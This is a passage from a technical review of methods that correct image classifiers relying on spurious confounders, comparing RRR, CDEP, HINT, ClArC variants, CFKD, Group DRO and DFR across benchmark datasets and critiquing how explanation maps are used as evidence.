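On the digits, every method brought accuracy to within about two percentage points of that of a network that never saw a square. RRR matched that network's accuracy, so randomly shaded squares can have caused wrong answers on at most 1.2% of the test images. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), who introduced CDEP in *Interpretations are Useful*, got similar results over thirty runs with a different network. RRR raised accuracy from 60.1% to 99.0%, and CDEP raised it to 97.2%.

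The methods differ more clearly on the clothing images. RRR, RBR and counterexamples recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, while RRR-G and CDEP remained more than ten points short. Networks trained with these two methods scored only about 90% even on the training images, so the penalties seem to have made the clothes harder to learn. The networks may also still use the squares. Accuracy on new images with matching squares would help to distinguish these explanations, but the comparison does not include it.

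HINT, which had worked on the digits, made almost no difference on clothing.

### What the maps show after revision

The WR scores below are percentages, with digits before the stroke and clothing after it.

| Training | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 23.1 / 25.0 | 38.7 / 34.8 | 59.8 / 57.6 |
| RRR | 0.0 / 0.0 | 13.3 / 24.2 | 32.1 / 27.4 |
| RRR-G | 11.9 / 2.1 | 1.5 / 4.6 | 33.3 / 38.1 |
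| RBR | 2.0 / 6.0 | 15.2 / 16.0 | 37.7 / 34.9 |
| CDEP | 15.0 / 15.9 | 27.8 / 39.1 | 37.9 / 40.2 |
| HINT | 11.9 / 29.4 | 46.8 / 27.8 | 53.8 / 51.4 |
| Counterexamples | 7.3 / 8.1 | 14.7 / 24.4 | 36.9 / 31.1 |

Most scores fall, but CDEP raised the Grad-CAM score on clothing and HINT raised two scores. Friedrich and colleagues nevertheless write that XIL lowers the score for every method. HINT's 11.9 may be a misprint, because a follow-up paper from the same group gives 21.9 with the same standard deviation and otherwise identical figures for HINT on the digits.

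Accuracy and the Grad-CAM maps also diverged under HINT. Accuracy on the digits rose by almost 18 points, even though Grad-CAM highlighted more of the square than before. On clothing, Grad-CAM highlighted less of the square, but accuracy did not improve.

A remaining score of 30% under LIME is hard to interpret. The network may still respond to the square, or LIME may highlight the square for other reasons, such as how unusual an image looks with a region painted over. The WR scores of a network trained without squares would provide a baseline, since that network could not have learned the shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues report its accuracy but not its WR scores. In the watermark study by Clark and colleagues, maps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without watermarks, which suggests that this baseline could be well above zero.

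### Faulty masks, few masks and late correction

Friedrich and colleagues repeated the training with masks that covered only half of the relevant region, to imitate human error. As a sanity check, they also used arbitrary masks, which should have no effect. These covered a 5 by 3 pixel rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom edge, away from both the square and the digit. The table gives the change in test accuracy compared with no correction, in percentage points.

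| Method | Digits: correct | Digits: half | Digits: arbitrary | Clothing: correct | Clothing: half | Clothing: arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| RRR-G | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| RBR | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| HINT | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
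| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

RRR's results are consistent with its effect coming from the content of the masks. On the digits, however, CDEP worked almost as well with arbitrary masks as with correct ones. With empty masks, its gain was only 3.5 points, less than the variation between runs. CDEP's improvement therefore seems to depend on a penalty somewhere in the image, but not specifically at the square, which recovered accuracy alone would not have shown.

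RBR lost 22.1 points on the digits, with a standard deviation of 39.6, which suggests that training collapsed in some runs but not others. Friedrich and colleagues likewise suspect the network ended up guessing.

They describe half masks as nearly as good as correct ones, but with half masks RRR-G lost about half of its gain on the digits, and counterexamples lost even more. The strangest result is HINT's on clothing, where it gained 21 points when the mask covered half of the garment and nothing when it covered the whole garment. The comparison does not explain this, so HINT's 58.2% is a poor guide to what rewards can achieve in general.

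RRR recovered accuracy with a few dozen masks, and counterexamples did so with far more corrections. Either method might need more corrections than that to make the output steady.

In all these experiments the correction was present from the start of training, so the methods may have kept the network from learning the shortcut rather than made it unlearn one. A developer who discovers a confounder usually has a network that already relies on it. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained a network for 50 epochs without correction and then switched on each method. Accuracy recovered with every method except CDEP and RBR. With RRR, accuracy dropped sharply before it rose, because the penalty suddenly became very large. They think better tuning would avoid the drop.

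### Fitting to the explainer

RRR penalises input gradients during training, so it reduces the WR score to zero when the score is measured with input gradients. RRR-G penalises Grad-CAM explanations and does best under Grad-CAM for the same reason. Friedrich and colleagues call this overfitting to the explainer. Because the same explainer is used in training and testing, a low score doesn't by itself show that the network has stopped using the confounder.

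Comparing RRR with counterexamples, which do not penalise any map, suggests how much of the improvement comes from this fitting. On the digits, the two methods have nearly the same accuracy and similar WR scores under Grad-CAM and LIME, but under input gradients RRR scores 0.0 and counterexamples 7.3. RRR's perfect score is therefore weak evidence that its network depends less on the square than the network trained with counterexamples does.

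Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, proposed penalising several explanations at once:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \sum_i \lambda_i L_i^{\text{xil}},$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the usual loss for wrong answers, and each $L_i^{\text{xil}}$ is the penalty from one method with its own strength $\lambda_i$. They also added integrated gradients to the explainers used for testing. The table shows results for the digits, in per cent.

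| Training | WR, input gradients | WR, integrated gradients | WR, Grad-CAM | WR, LIME | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 | 98.8 |
| Counterexamples | 7.3 | 19.0 | 14.7 | 36.9 | 98.9 |
| RRR and RRR-G | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 29.6 | 98.1 |
| RRR, RRR-G and RBR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 27.9 | 98.3 |

The mixtures cleared the maps of every explainer they penalised. LIME is the fairest test, because no method trained against it and it does not use gradients. The LIME score fell only from 32.1 with RRR alone to 27.9 with all three penalties. Combining explainers improved the penalised maps much more than it strengthened the evidence that the network ignores the square.

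Adding HINT's rewards to RRR's penalties lowered the score on the digits from 98.8% to 94.4%. On clothing, the combination scored 89.4%, so adding RRR overcame the problem HINT had on its own.

### Maps that change while behaviour stays

The argument for XIL assumes that changing an explanation changes what the network computes, but two studies show that an explanation map can change almost completely while the predictions stay the same.

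Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, changed the image. They searched for a barely visible alteration that would give an image $x$ a chosen map $h^t$, by minimising

$$\|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2.$$

Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the altered image, $h$ computes the map and $g$ computes the network's output. The first part pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output where it was. In one example, an altered picture of a dog produced the same map as a picture of a cat. The method worked for six explainers, including integrated gradients and LRP, on 100 randomly selected images each, without ever changing the network's classification.

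Dombrowski and colleagues trace the effect to curvature. The images for which the network gives the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to this surface. Where the surface bends sharply, nearly identical images can have very different gradients, and ReLU networks have many sharp kinks. Computing the map with a smoothed version of the network largely restores the original map.

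Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, changed the network and left the images alone. This is closer to XIL, which also changes a network in order to change its maps. Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants by

$$0.9\cdot\text{gender} + 0.1\cdot\text{income}.$$

The input gradient shows that gender matters most. Now the bank adds the taxes each applicant paid as an input, which are always 40% of income. The expression $0.4\cdot\text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is then zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the model's output without changing any score. The gradient becomes 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. The bank discriminates as before, but the explanation now points to the applicant's finances.

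Images leave far more room to change a network's gradient map without changing its outputs on real data. Real photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel combinations. Training determines how the network responds to changes that lead from one realistic image to another, but hardly constrains its response to other changes. Anders and colleagues prove that if the data lie on a smooth $d$-dimensional surface in a $D$-dimensional pixel space, then for any target map there is another classifier that gives the same outputs on all the data and has a gradient map within a mean squared error of $d/D$ of that target. They also retrained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 until their gradient maps showed the number 42, which changed accuracy by about 0.2%.

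The training loss used by Anders and colleagues closely resembles that of RRR, with one term for the outputs and another for the explanation map. They required the new network to reproduce the old outputs, while XIL requires the right labels. These requirements are nearly the same on confounded training images, because the unrevised network already gets the labels right. A network that still uses the square but has a blank corner in its map would therefore achieve a low XIL loss. Training need not find this solution, and the recovered accuracy in Decoy MNIST shows that it mostly found a better one. Without a decorrelated test set, however, a developer could not tell whether the network still used the square.

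Anders and colleagues also propose a more robust map. They keep only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which the data vary, which they estimate from similar training images or with a second network. This would work badly for the decoy square. Every training image of a 7 has a square of shade 80, so changing the shade while keeping the strokes produces an image unlike the training data. The map would tend to discard the network's response to that change. Repainting the square and recording the output avoids this problem because it needs no map.

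### Skin lesions with coloured patches

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive contains close-up photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. About half of the benign images show a coloured patch beside the lesion, and none of the malignant ones do, so a network can learn to use the patch to classify a lesion as benign.

Friedrich and colleagues tested the six methods on about 21,000 of these images from the 2019 collection, using VGG16, a standard network pretrained on ImageNet. They built two test sets with the same malignant images. The benign images have no patches in one set and all have patches in the other. All figures are percentages.

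| Training | Accuracy, no patches | Accuracy, benign images with patches | WR, input gradients | WR, Grad-CAM | WR, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.4 | 93.0 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| RRR | 88.1 | 94.2 | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
| RRR-G | 88.4 | 92.3 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |
| RBR | 80.3 | 94.5 | 17.2 | 28.5 | 58.0 |
| CDEP | 87.9 | 92.3 | 25.5 | 5.4 | 67.4 |
| HINT | 87.7 | 92.8 | 31.1 | 22.0 | 60.9 |
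| Counterexamples | 87.5 | 92.6 | 32.7 | 36.6 | 61.5 |

No method raised accuracy on the images without patches. Most WR scores fell, and Friedrich and colleagues take this as a sign that XIL still improved the explanations. The lower scores, especially RRR-G's 0.9 under Grad-CAM, could equally result from the network fitting to the explainer.

Every network did better when the benign images had patches, and Friedrich and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the networks still use the patches. With RRR, the difference between the two test sets grew from 4.6 to 6.1 points, even though its WR scores fell under all three explainers. But the two sets contain different benign lesions, and those with patches may be easier for some other reason. Testing the same photographs with and without the patch would be a cleaner comparison.

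Accuracy was also unlikely to reveal the shortcut. Half of the benign training images have no patch, so the network must learn other features to distinguish them from malignant ones, and it can use these features on test images without patches. The shortcut causes errors when a malignant lesion has a patch beside it. Neither test set contains such an image, so a network that classified every patched image as benign would lose no accuracy on either set. The unchanged 88.4% is therefore not good evidence that the methods failed, and it cannot show that they succeeded. Pasting patches next to malignant lesions would test the shortcut directly, as pasting the source tag onto the Ferrari did.

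### Why CDEP's inventors found an improvement

Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on ISIC images before this comparison, also with VGG16, and reported that it helped. They used two measures other than accuracy, AUC and F1. AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random malignant image as more suspicious than a random benign one. F1 combines the share of malignant lesions that the network finds with the share of its malignant predictions that are correct. A perfect network scores 1 on both.

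| Training | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| No correction, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The choice of measure may explain much of the disagreement. Only 2,282 of the 21,654 images used by Rieger and colleagues are malignant, so accuracy mostly reflects performance on the benign ones. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 images, 190 are malignant. One network detects 114 malignant lesions and raises 40 false alarms, while another detects 150 and raises 76. Both make 116 errors and have an accuracy of 88.4%, but their F1 scores are 0.66 and 0.72. An F1 improvement of the size that Rieger and colleagues report could therefore leave accuracy unchanged.

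They also trained differently, giving the two classes equal weight in the loss and freezing the early layers of the pretrained network so that only the last layers learned. In the comparison by Friedrich and colleagues, most networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, which leaves little error from which to learn better features.

CDEP's improvement on skin lesions is small. Leaving the patched images out of training achieved about half of it without using explanations. CDEP's advantage over that simpler method is 0.01 in AUC and 0.02 in F1, averaged over three runs. Since CDEP also improved accuracy on the decoy images when the masks were arbitrary, its success on skin lesions does not show that the network learned to ignore the patches. Training with masks placed elsewhere in the photographs would have been a useful control.

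RRR's poor result is equally uncertain. Rieger and colleagues conclude that penalising gradients impedes the learning of relevant features, but memory limits forced them to use small batches and a low learning rate, and they could not search widely for better settings. RRR did not impede learning in this way in the later comparison. The absolute figures also vary. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.73 for CDEP on images without patches.

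Masks are also hard to obtain for photographs. *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (2023) argues that marking every skin image pixel by pixel is too expensive. Rieger and colleagues avoided this by having software divide each image into segments and mark those whose colour differed strongly from light skin. This works for brightly coloured patches, but someone has to know about them beforehand.

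### Dark corners

After the network was trained with RRR, a Grad-CAM map of one lesion highlighted the dark corners of the photograph, a cue that Friedrich and colleagues had not known about. If the network switched from the patches to the corners, it is a counterexample to the assumption that a network kept from relying on one wrong reason will rely on a right one.

The only evidence that the revised network uses the corners is an explanation map. Nobody brightened the corners to see whether the prediction changed, so the network may not have used them. It may also have used them all along, and they went unnoticed because the patches stood out more on the earlier maps. Friedrich and colleagues regard finding the corners as a benefit of XIL, because a person who sees them can mark them in the next round. The rounds would then have to continue until no further wrong reason appeared, and a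 person would have to recognise each one.

HINT's map of the same image looked better and highlighted the lesion. But HINT trains the network to produce good Grad-CAM maps, and its WR score under LIME was still 60.9. Its accuracy was slightly lower than the unrevised network's.

### Gender classification

Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, studied a naturally occurring bias. They selected 1,830 everyday photographs from MS COCO, each showing one person, and the first author labelled half male and half female. An unrevised network classified 74.58% of the test images correctly, and 74% of the total importance in its maps lay on the background.

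They tested CAIPI, RRR and a hybrid that first adds CAIPI's altered copies and then trains with RRR's penalty. Existing outlines of the people served as masks in place of human feedback, with everything outside them marked as irrelevant. In each round, the software selected five images, either those on which the network was uncertain or those it classified correctly with more than 90% confidence. CAIPI made one, three or five copies of each selected image and distorted the background's colours in them. The explainers were Grad-CAM and bounded logit attention (BLA), a module trained together with the network to choose which of the network's feature maps to use.

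The table shows some of the 22 combinations.

| Training | Background's share of importance | Accuracy | Women's share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 74% | 74.58% | 53.8% |
| CAIPI, uncertain images, 1 copy | 70% | 75.42% | 52.8% |
| CAIPI, uncertain images, 5 copies | 82% | 71.19% | 48.7% |
| CAIPI, confident images, 5 copies | 58% | 66.10% | 52.0% |
| RRR with BLA, confident images | 64% | 72.35% | 53.0% |
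| Hybrid with BLA, confident images, 1 copy | 54% | 74.85% | 53.2% |
| Hybrid with BLA, confident images, 5 copies | 49% | 72.18% | 53.3% |

The maps shifted towards the person in most settings, and most strongly with the hybrid. Satriani and colleagues found that images the network classified confidently usually worked better than those it was uncertain about, the opposite of the usual result in active learning. One would expect this if a confounder makes the network confident.

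The revised network was more accurate than the unrevised one in only two of the 22 combinations. The larger gain, 0.84 percentage points, is about two pictures in a test set of 257. Lower accuracy does not prove that the methods failed. The test images come from the same collection as the training images and probably share its biases, so a network that stops using a helpful background should lose some accuracy on them.

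The fairness result is weaker than it appears. Satriani and colleagues cite CAIPI with confident images and five copies as an example of more balanced errors, but its accuracy was more than eight points lower than the unrevised network's. In a test set of 257 images, the errors on women would rise from about 35 to 45 and those on men from about 30 to 42. The balance improved because the network got worse for both groups, and more so for men. In five of the 22 combinations, women's share of the errors increased.

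The study also evaluated RRR and the hybrid with the same explainer used in their training, so their maps may have improved partly by fitting to that explainer. CAIPI's maps do not have this problem because its training does not penalise any map. The outlines include clothing, so no correction discouraged the network from using clothing to predict gender. Reliance on the background could be tested directly by using the outlines to place each person in front of several backgrounds and counting how often the predicted gender changes.

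## Confounders that no mask can mark off

A mask can forbid the corner square because the square and the digit occupy different pixels, but a mask over a coloured digit would forbid its shape along with its colour. In ColorMNIST, each digit has its own colour in the training set, and the colours no longer match the digits in the test set. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, report that a simple convolutional network scored 100% on the training images and 23% on the test images. It classified a 0 in the colour of the training nines as a 9. The Grad-CAM map for this mistake highlights the strokes of the 0, as it should for a network that uses shape, so it does not show that colour decided the answer.

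Other confounders that overlap the object in the same way include the stain on a tissue slice, the brightness of an X-ray, the size of a cell, and a person's sex when the task is to recognise blond hair.

A small calculation shows what a correction would need to do. Suppose a pixel on a stroke has a red value $r$ and a green value $g$, so that its brightness is $r+g$ and its colour is $r-g$. Let the network's score be

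$$f = w_b(r+g) + w_c(r-g).$$

The derivatives with respect to $r$ and $g$ are $w_b+w_c$ and $w_b-w_c$. If a person marks the pixel, the gradient penalty of RRR is the sum of their squares, $2w_b^2+2w_c^2$, so training pushes both the brightness weight $w_b$ and the colour weight $w_c$ towards zero. But if $r$ rises while $g$ falls by the same amount, the score changes at the rate $2w_c$. Penalising the square of that rate pushes only $w_c$ towards zero, so the model can stop using colour and still use brightness, even though both properties share the pixel.

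In this example, the direction follows from how computers store colour, but no comparable formula in pixel values exists for a person's sex. Researchers have therefore looked for the confounder in other descriptions of the image, or found ways to correct the network without describing the confounder.

### Rules about objects

Stammer and colleagues built a dataset called CLEVR-Hans from computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. In CLEVR-Hans3, a scene belongs to the first class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is grey in every training and validation image but has a random colour in the test images. The second class requires a small sphere and a small metal cube, and the sphere is always metal in the training and validation images but not in the test images. The third class has no confounder. CLEVR-Hans7 has seven classes, four of them confounded,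 and some of its rules involve the positions of objects. Each class has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images.

Their classifier has two modules. One turns the image into a table with a row for each object and columns for properties such as "large", "cube" and "grey". The other classifies the scene from this table. Integrated gradients then score each entry of the table instead of each pixel, so a person can see that "grey" influenced the classification and reject its use. The rule "never use grey" becomes a mask over the grey column, which applies to every object in every image. Training can use the same kinds of loss as before, with the table's entries in place of pixels.

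The figures below are accuracies in per cent.

| Network | CLEVR-Hans3, validation | CLEVR-Hans3, test | CLEVR-Hans7, validation | CLEVR-Hans7, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, no correction | 99.6 | 70.3 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
| Convolutional, masks over the relevant objects | 99.7 | 70.8 | 96.1 | 89.3 |
| Two modules, no correction | 98.6 | 81.7 | 96.9 | 91.0 |
| Two modules, feedback on the table | 100.0 | 91.3 | 98.8 | 95.0 |

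Training with masks made the convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps highlight the relevant objects more clearly, but accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 hardly changed. A mask can mark the grey cube, which is the right object, but it cannot mark the cube's colour as the wrong property. The masks did help on CLEVR-Hans7, perhaps because finding the relevant objects is a larger part of the difficulty there.

The last row of the table overstates what a simple objection can achieve, because the feedback consisted of the true class rules, which told the network which entries should count. Stammer and colleagues also tested the single rule "never use grey". Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Because the classes are equally large, the gain on the first class alone would have raised overall accuracy by about ten points, so the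 other two classes must have lost an average of about 13 points each. The network may have assigned too many scenes from those classes to the first class once it no longer required a grey cube. The results also varied by several points between runs.

The approach depends on the table, because a rule can only forbid a property that has a column. Stammer and colleagues trained the first module on scenes with labels for every object's properties, which tissue slices do not come with. They also simulated the person who gives the feedback.

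### A direction inside the network

Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) in 2018 to describe a concept in an ordinary network without building a table. The method splits the network at one layer. The part up to that layer turns an image $x$ into a list of activations $a(x)$, and the remaining part, the head $\tilde f$, computes the class scores from that list. A person supplies some images that contain the concept and some that do not. The CAV is a direction $h$ in the space of activations that points from the images without the concept to the images with it. The network's sensitivity to the concept is then

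$$S = \nabla_a \tilde f(a)\cdot h,$$

the rate at which a class score changes when the activations move slightly along $h$.

The person only has to say whether each image contains the confounder, for example whether a slide comes from hospital A. Delzer and Bender explain that all these images should usually belong to the same class. Otherwise, because the confounder correlates with the label, the direction would also capture the class itself.

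The usual way to find $h$ is to train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations and use its weights. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, found that this often gives the wrong direction. A constructed example with two activations shows why. Let $t$ be 1 for images with the confounder and 0 for the others, and let

$$a_1 = t + n, \qquad a_2 = n,$$

where $n$ is some unrelated variation, such as lighting. Adding the confounder changes the activations by $(1,0)$. But a linear classifier can separate the groups perfectly with $a_1-a_2=t$, so its direction is $(1,-1)$. A head that computes $a_1+a_2$ has zero sensitivity along $(1,-1)$, although adding the confounder raises its score by 1. A penalty on that sensitivity would miss the shortcut entirely.

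Dreyer and colleagues instead favour a signal CAV, which measures how each activation varies with the confounder:

$$h = \sum_x \big(a(x)-\bar a\big)\big(t(x)-\bar t\,\big),$$

where the bars denote averages. In the example $a_2$ does not vary with $t$, so $h$ points along $(1,0)$, as it should.

To check this on real networks, Dreyer and colleagues added known artefacts to images and measured how the activations changed. They compared each CAV with the average change by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide. Signal CAVs scored above 0.9, while CAVs from linear classifiers and regressions scored below 0.6. Heatmaps of the different CAVs looked much alike for these artefacts, so a CAV could produce a convincing heatmap even when its direction was inaccurate.

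### Removing, adding or penalising the direction

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a family of methods that correct a trained network. The projective version, P-ClArC, inserts a layer that replaces the activations $a$ of each image with

$$a' = (I - vv^{\top})\,a + vv^{\top} z,$$

where $v$ is the CAV scaled to length 1 and $z$ is the average activation of images without the confounder. The first term removes whatever $a$ has along $v$, and the second puts back what an average clean image has there. With $v=(1,0)$, $a=(5,2)$ and $z=(1,3)$, the result is $(1,2)$. Every image now has the value 1 along $v$, so the head cannot use that direction to tell images apart.

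If the confounder occurred in only one class during training, the network may not need further training, because it already classifies clean images well. Otherwise, a developer retrains the head and keeps the earlier layers fixed. If those layers changed too, they might encode the confounder in a different direction, which the projection would not remove.

The augmentive version, A-ClArC, uses the same formula but takes $z$ from images that contain the confounder. Every image then appears to contain it, and the original head would tend to assign all of them to the confounded class. The head must therefore be retrained to distinguish the classes by other features, because the confounder no longer varies.

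Dreyer and colleagues' own method, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), leaves the activations as they are and adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L_{\text{RR}}(x) = \Big(\nabla_a\big[m\cdot\tilde f(a(x))\big]\cdot h\Big)^2 .$$

It closely resembles the RRR penalty, with each part moved from pixels to activations.

| Part of the penalty | RRR | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Sum of the log-probabilities | Sum of the class scores, weighted by $m$ |
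| Derivative with respect to | Pixels | Activations of an inner layer |
| What picks out the wrong reason | A mask for each image | One direction $h$ for all images |
| What gets squared | The derivative at each marked pixel | The derivative along $h$ |
| What a person supplies | Marked regions | A yes or no for each of a sample of images |

In RRR's sum, opposite effects on two classes can cancel. To prevent this, Dreyer and colleagues draw each weight in $m$ at random from 1 and −1 for every image. Suppose moving along $h$ raises one class score at a rate of 2 and lowers another at the same rate. When the two weights have different signs, the weighted effects add up to 4 or −4 and the penalty is 16. When the signs match, the penalty is zero. Averaged over all sign choices, the penalty equals the sum of the squared rates for the classes, here 8. Setting $m$ to 1 for one class and 0 for the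 others limits the correction to that class, which is useful when a confounder for one class is a valid feature of another.

Like RRR, RR-ClArC penalises only the response to small changes, so a network could still respond to larger ones.

Dreyer and colleagues tested the methods on two confounders with no location: increased brightness in X-rays of hands, and a hidden message written into the least significant bits of skin photographs. They also used a timestamp on ImageNet photographs and a natural bias in photographs of celebrities, where a visible collar counted as evidence against blond hair. In their heatmaps, RRR reduced reliance on the timestamp and the collar, but with the two confounders that had no location, it tended to shift the network's attention to arbitrary features. RR-ClArC reduced the confounder's relevance most reliably. These heatmaps are weaker evidence than tests that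 vary the confounder.

### When the confounder and the object share a direction

P-ClArC works without side effects only if the confounder's direction is perpendicular to the directions of the features the network needs. Suppose the confounder points along $(1,0)$ and a useful feature along $(0.8, 0.6)$. Removing the first coordinate shortens the useful feature from length 1 to 0.6, so noise in the other activations can obscure it more easily. If the two directions coincide, P-ClArC removes the useful feature entirely. Penalising the direction has a similar side effect, because a head that ignores the first coordinate can use only the feature's second component, 0.6.

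Delzer and Bender point out that P-ClArC alters every image, so an inaccurate direction can harm images that don't contain the confounder. It also applies the same projection to every class. Bareeva and colleagues proposed a reactive variant, R-ClArC, in *Reactive Model Correction* (2024), which suppresses the confounder conditionally to reduce harm to relevant features. Delzer and Bender did not test R-ClArC because it had appeared too recently.

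Choosing another layer may separate the directions. Delzer and Bender found that P-ClArC worked best directly after the first convolutional layer on their simplest dataset. On photographs of people with and without blond hair, the best layer was the fourth for one version of the data and the sixth for another, even though the confounder was the same, so knowing the confounder was not enough to choose the layer.

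### Images that flip the answer

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which Bender and others introduced in 2023, needs neither a mask nor a direction. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, extended and tested it. One of their datasets contains microscope images of ovarian follicles from rats. The task is to distinguish primordial follicles, which have a single layer of a certain type of cell, from growing ones, which have more. Growing follicles are usually larger, and a network can get most answers right from size alone. CFKD corrects the network as follows:

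1. An image generator takes a picture of a small primordial follicle and changes it as little as possible until the network answers "growing". If the network relies on size, the generator enlarges the follicle.
2. A teacher compares the two pictures and decides whether the class has really changed. Here it hasn't, because the follicle still has one layer of cells.
3. The new picture joins the training set with its original label, "primordial". If the generator had added cells and the teacher had agreed that the follicle was now growing, the software would have discarded the picture.
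4. The network trains on the enlarged set, and the procedure can start again.

The false flips add images of large primordial follicles, which are rare in the original data. CAIPI also trains on altered copies, but it needs people to mark the confounder and choose a filling. In CFKD, the search for a flip finds the change that affects the network's prediction, and the teacher only has to know the task. CFKD still works when the confounder matches the label in every training image, as in Decoy MNIST.

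CFKD also offers a measure for choosing between networks, called feedback accuracy, which is the share of flips on the validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. If the teacher accepts 30 of 100 flips before training and 80 afterwards, the network's answers now depend more on what defines the class. Ordinary validation accuracy might not show this improvement if the validation images share the confounder.

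The teacher can be a person, but most of the experiments used an oracle, a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. On simple synthetic images, a human teacher, an oracle and software with access to the correct masks all improved the network, while a teacher that gave random verdicts reduced its accuracy to chance. Bender and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge. But random verdicts also put wrong labels into the training set, so this control shows that bad feedback does harm, not how much extra images alone would help. Their test of ordinary augmentation with the same image generator is a better control. Augmentation raised accuracy from 51.3% to 63.1% on photographs of smiling and unsmiling people, compared with 79.6% for CFKD, and had little or no effect on four other datasets.

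CFKD depends heavily on the method for generating flips. When three older methods were tried in place of its usual one, two of them left accuracy on the synthetic images unchanged at 51.1%, and two lowered accuracy on tissue slides. CFKD's advantage was smaller with a large pretrained pathology model. With a new classifier on top of that model, CFKD scored 75.2% on the tissue slides, compared with 73.6% for a much simpler method that uses no explanations.

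### Two methods without explanations

That simpler method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), comes from a line of research that uses groups instead of explanations. A group is all images with the same class and the same confounder value. Two classes and two confounder values give four groups, for example small primordial, large primordial, small growing and large growing follicles. The minority groups are those in which the confounder doesn't have its usual value for the class.

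Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss over all images,

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\; L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. Suppose two large groups each contain 49% of the images and have a loss of 0.01, and two small groups each contain 1% and have a loss of 2. The average loss is only about 0.05, so ordinary training has little left to correct, but the worst group's loss is 2. In practice, training uses all groups and gives more weight to those with higher losses. It also needs strong weight decay, because a large network could otherwise memorise the few minority images.

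DFR retrains only the last layer of a trained network, using a set with the same number of images from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers already detect the relevant features and that the last layer merely gives the confounder too much weight.

Both methods require the confounder's value to be recorded for enough images. They don't require knowing where the confounder is or how the network computes its answer, so they apply to size or sex as easily as to a corner square.

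### The 2026 comparison

Delzer and Bender compared both methods with P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD in their reproducibility study of April 2026. They used five datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Boldness of a watermark in the corner |
| Blond | Is the person blond? | The person's sex |
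| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain metastases of breast cancer? | Colour of the slide, which depends on the hospital |
| Follicles | Is the follicle primordial or growing? | Size of the follicle |

Each dataset except Follicles has two versions, each with 1,000 images for training and validation. In the symmetric version, the four groups have 490, 10, 10 and 490 images, so both classes have a minority group. In the asymmetric version, they have 250, 250, 490 and 10. Each minority group's 10 images are split into eight for training and two for validation. Follicles has 1,507 images, with 117 in its smallest group. It is also the dataset closest to practice. Follicles grow as they mature, so their size would remain correlated with the class even in a representative sample, as the background does in the bird photographs of *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*.

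The table shows average group accuracy (the mean over the four groups) followed by worst group accuracy (the lowest of the four), both as percentages on test images. Every method except CFKD received the correct group labels.

| Dataset | No correction | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
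| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
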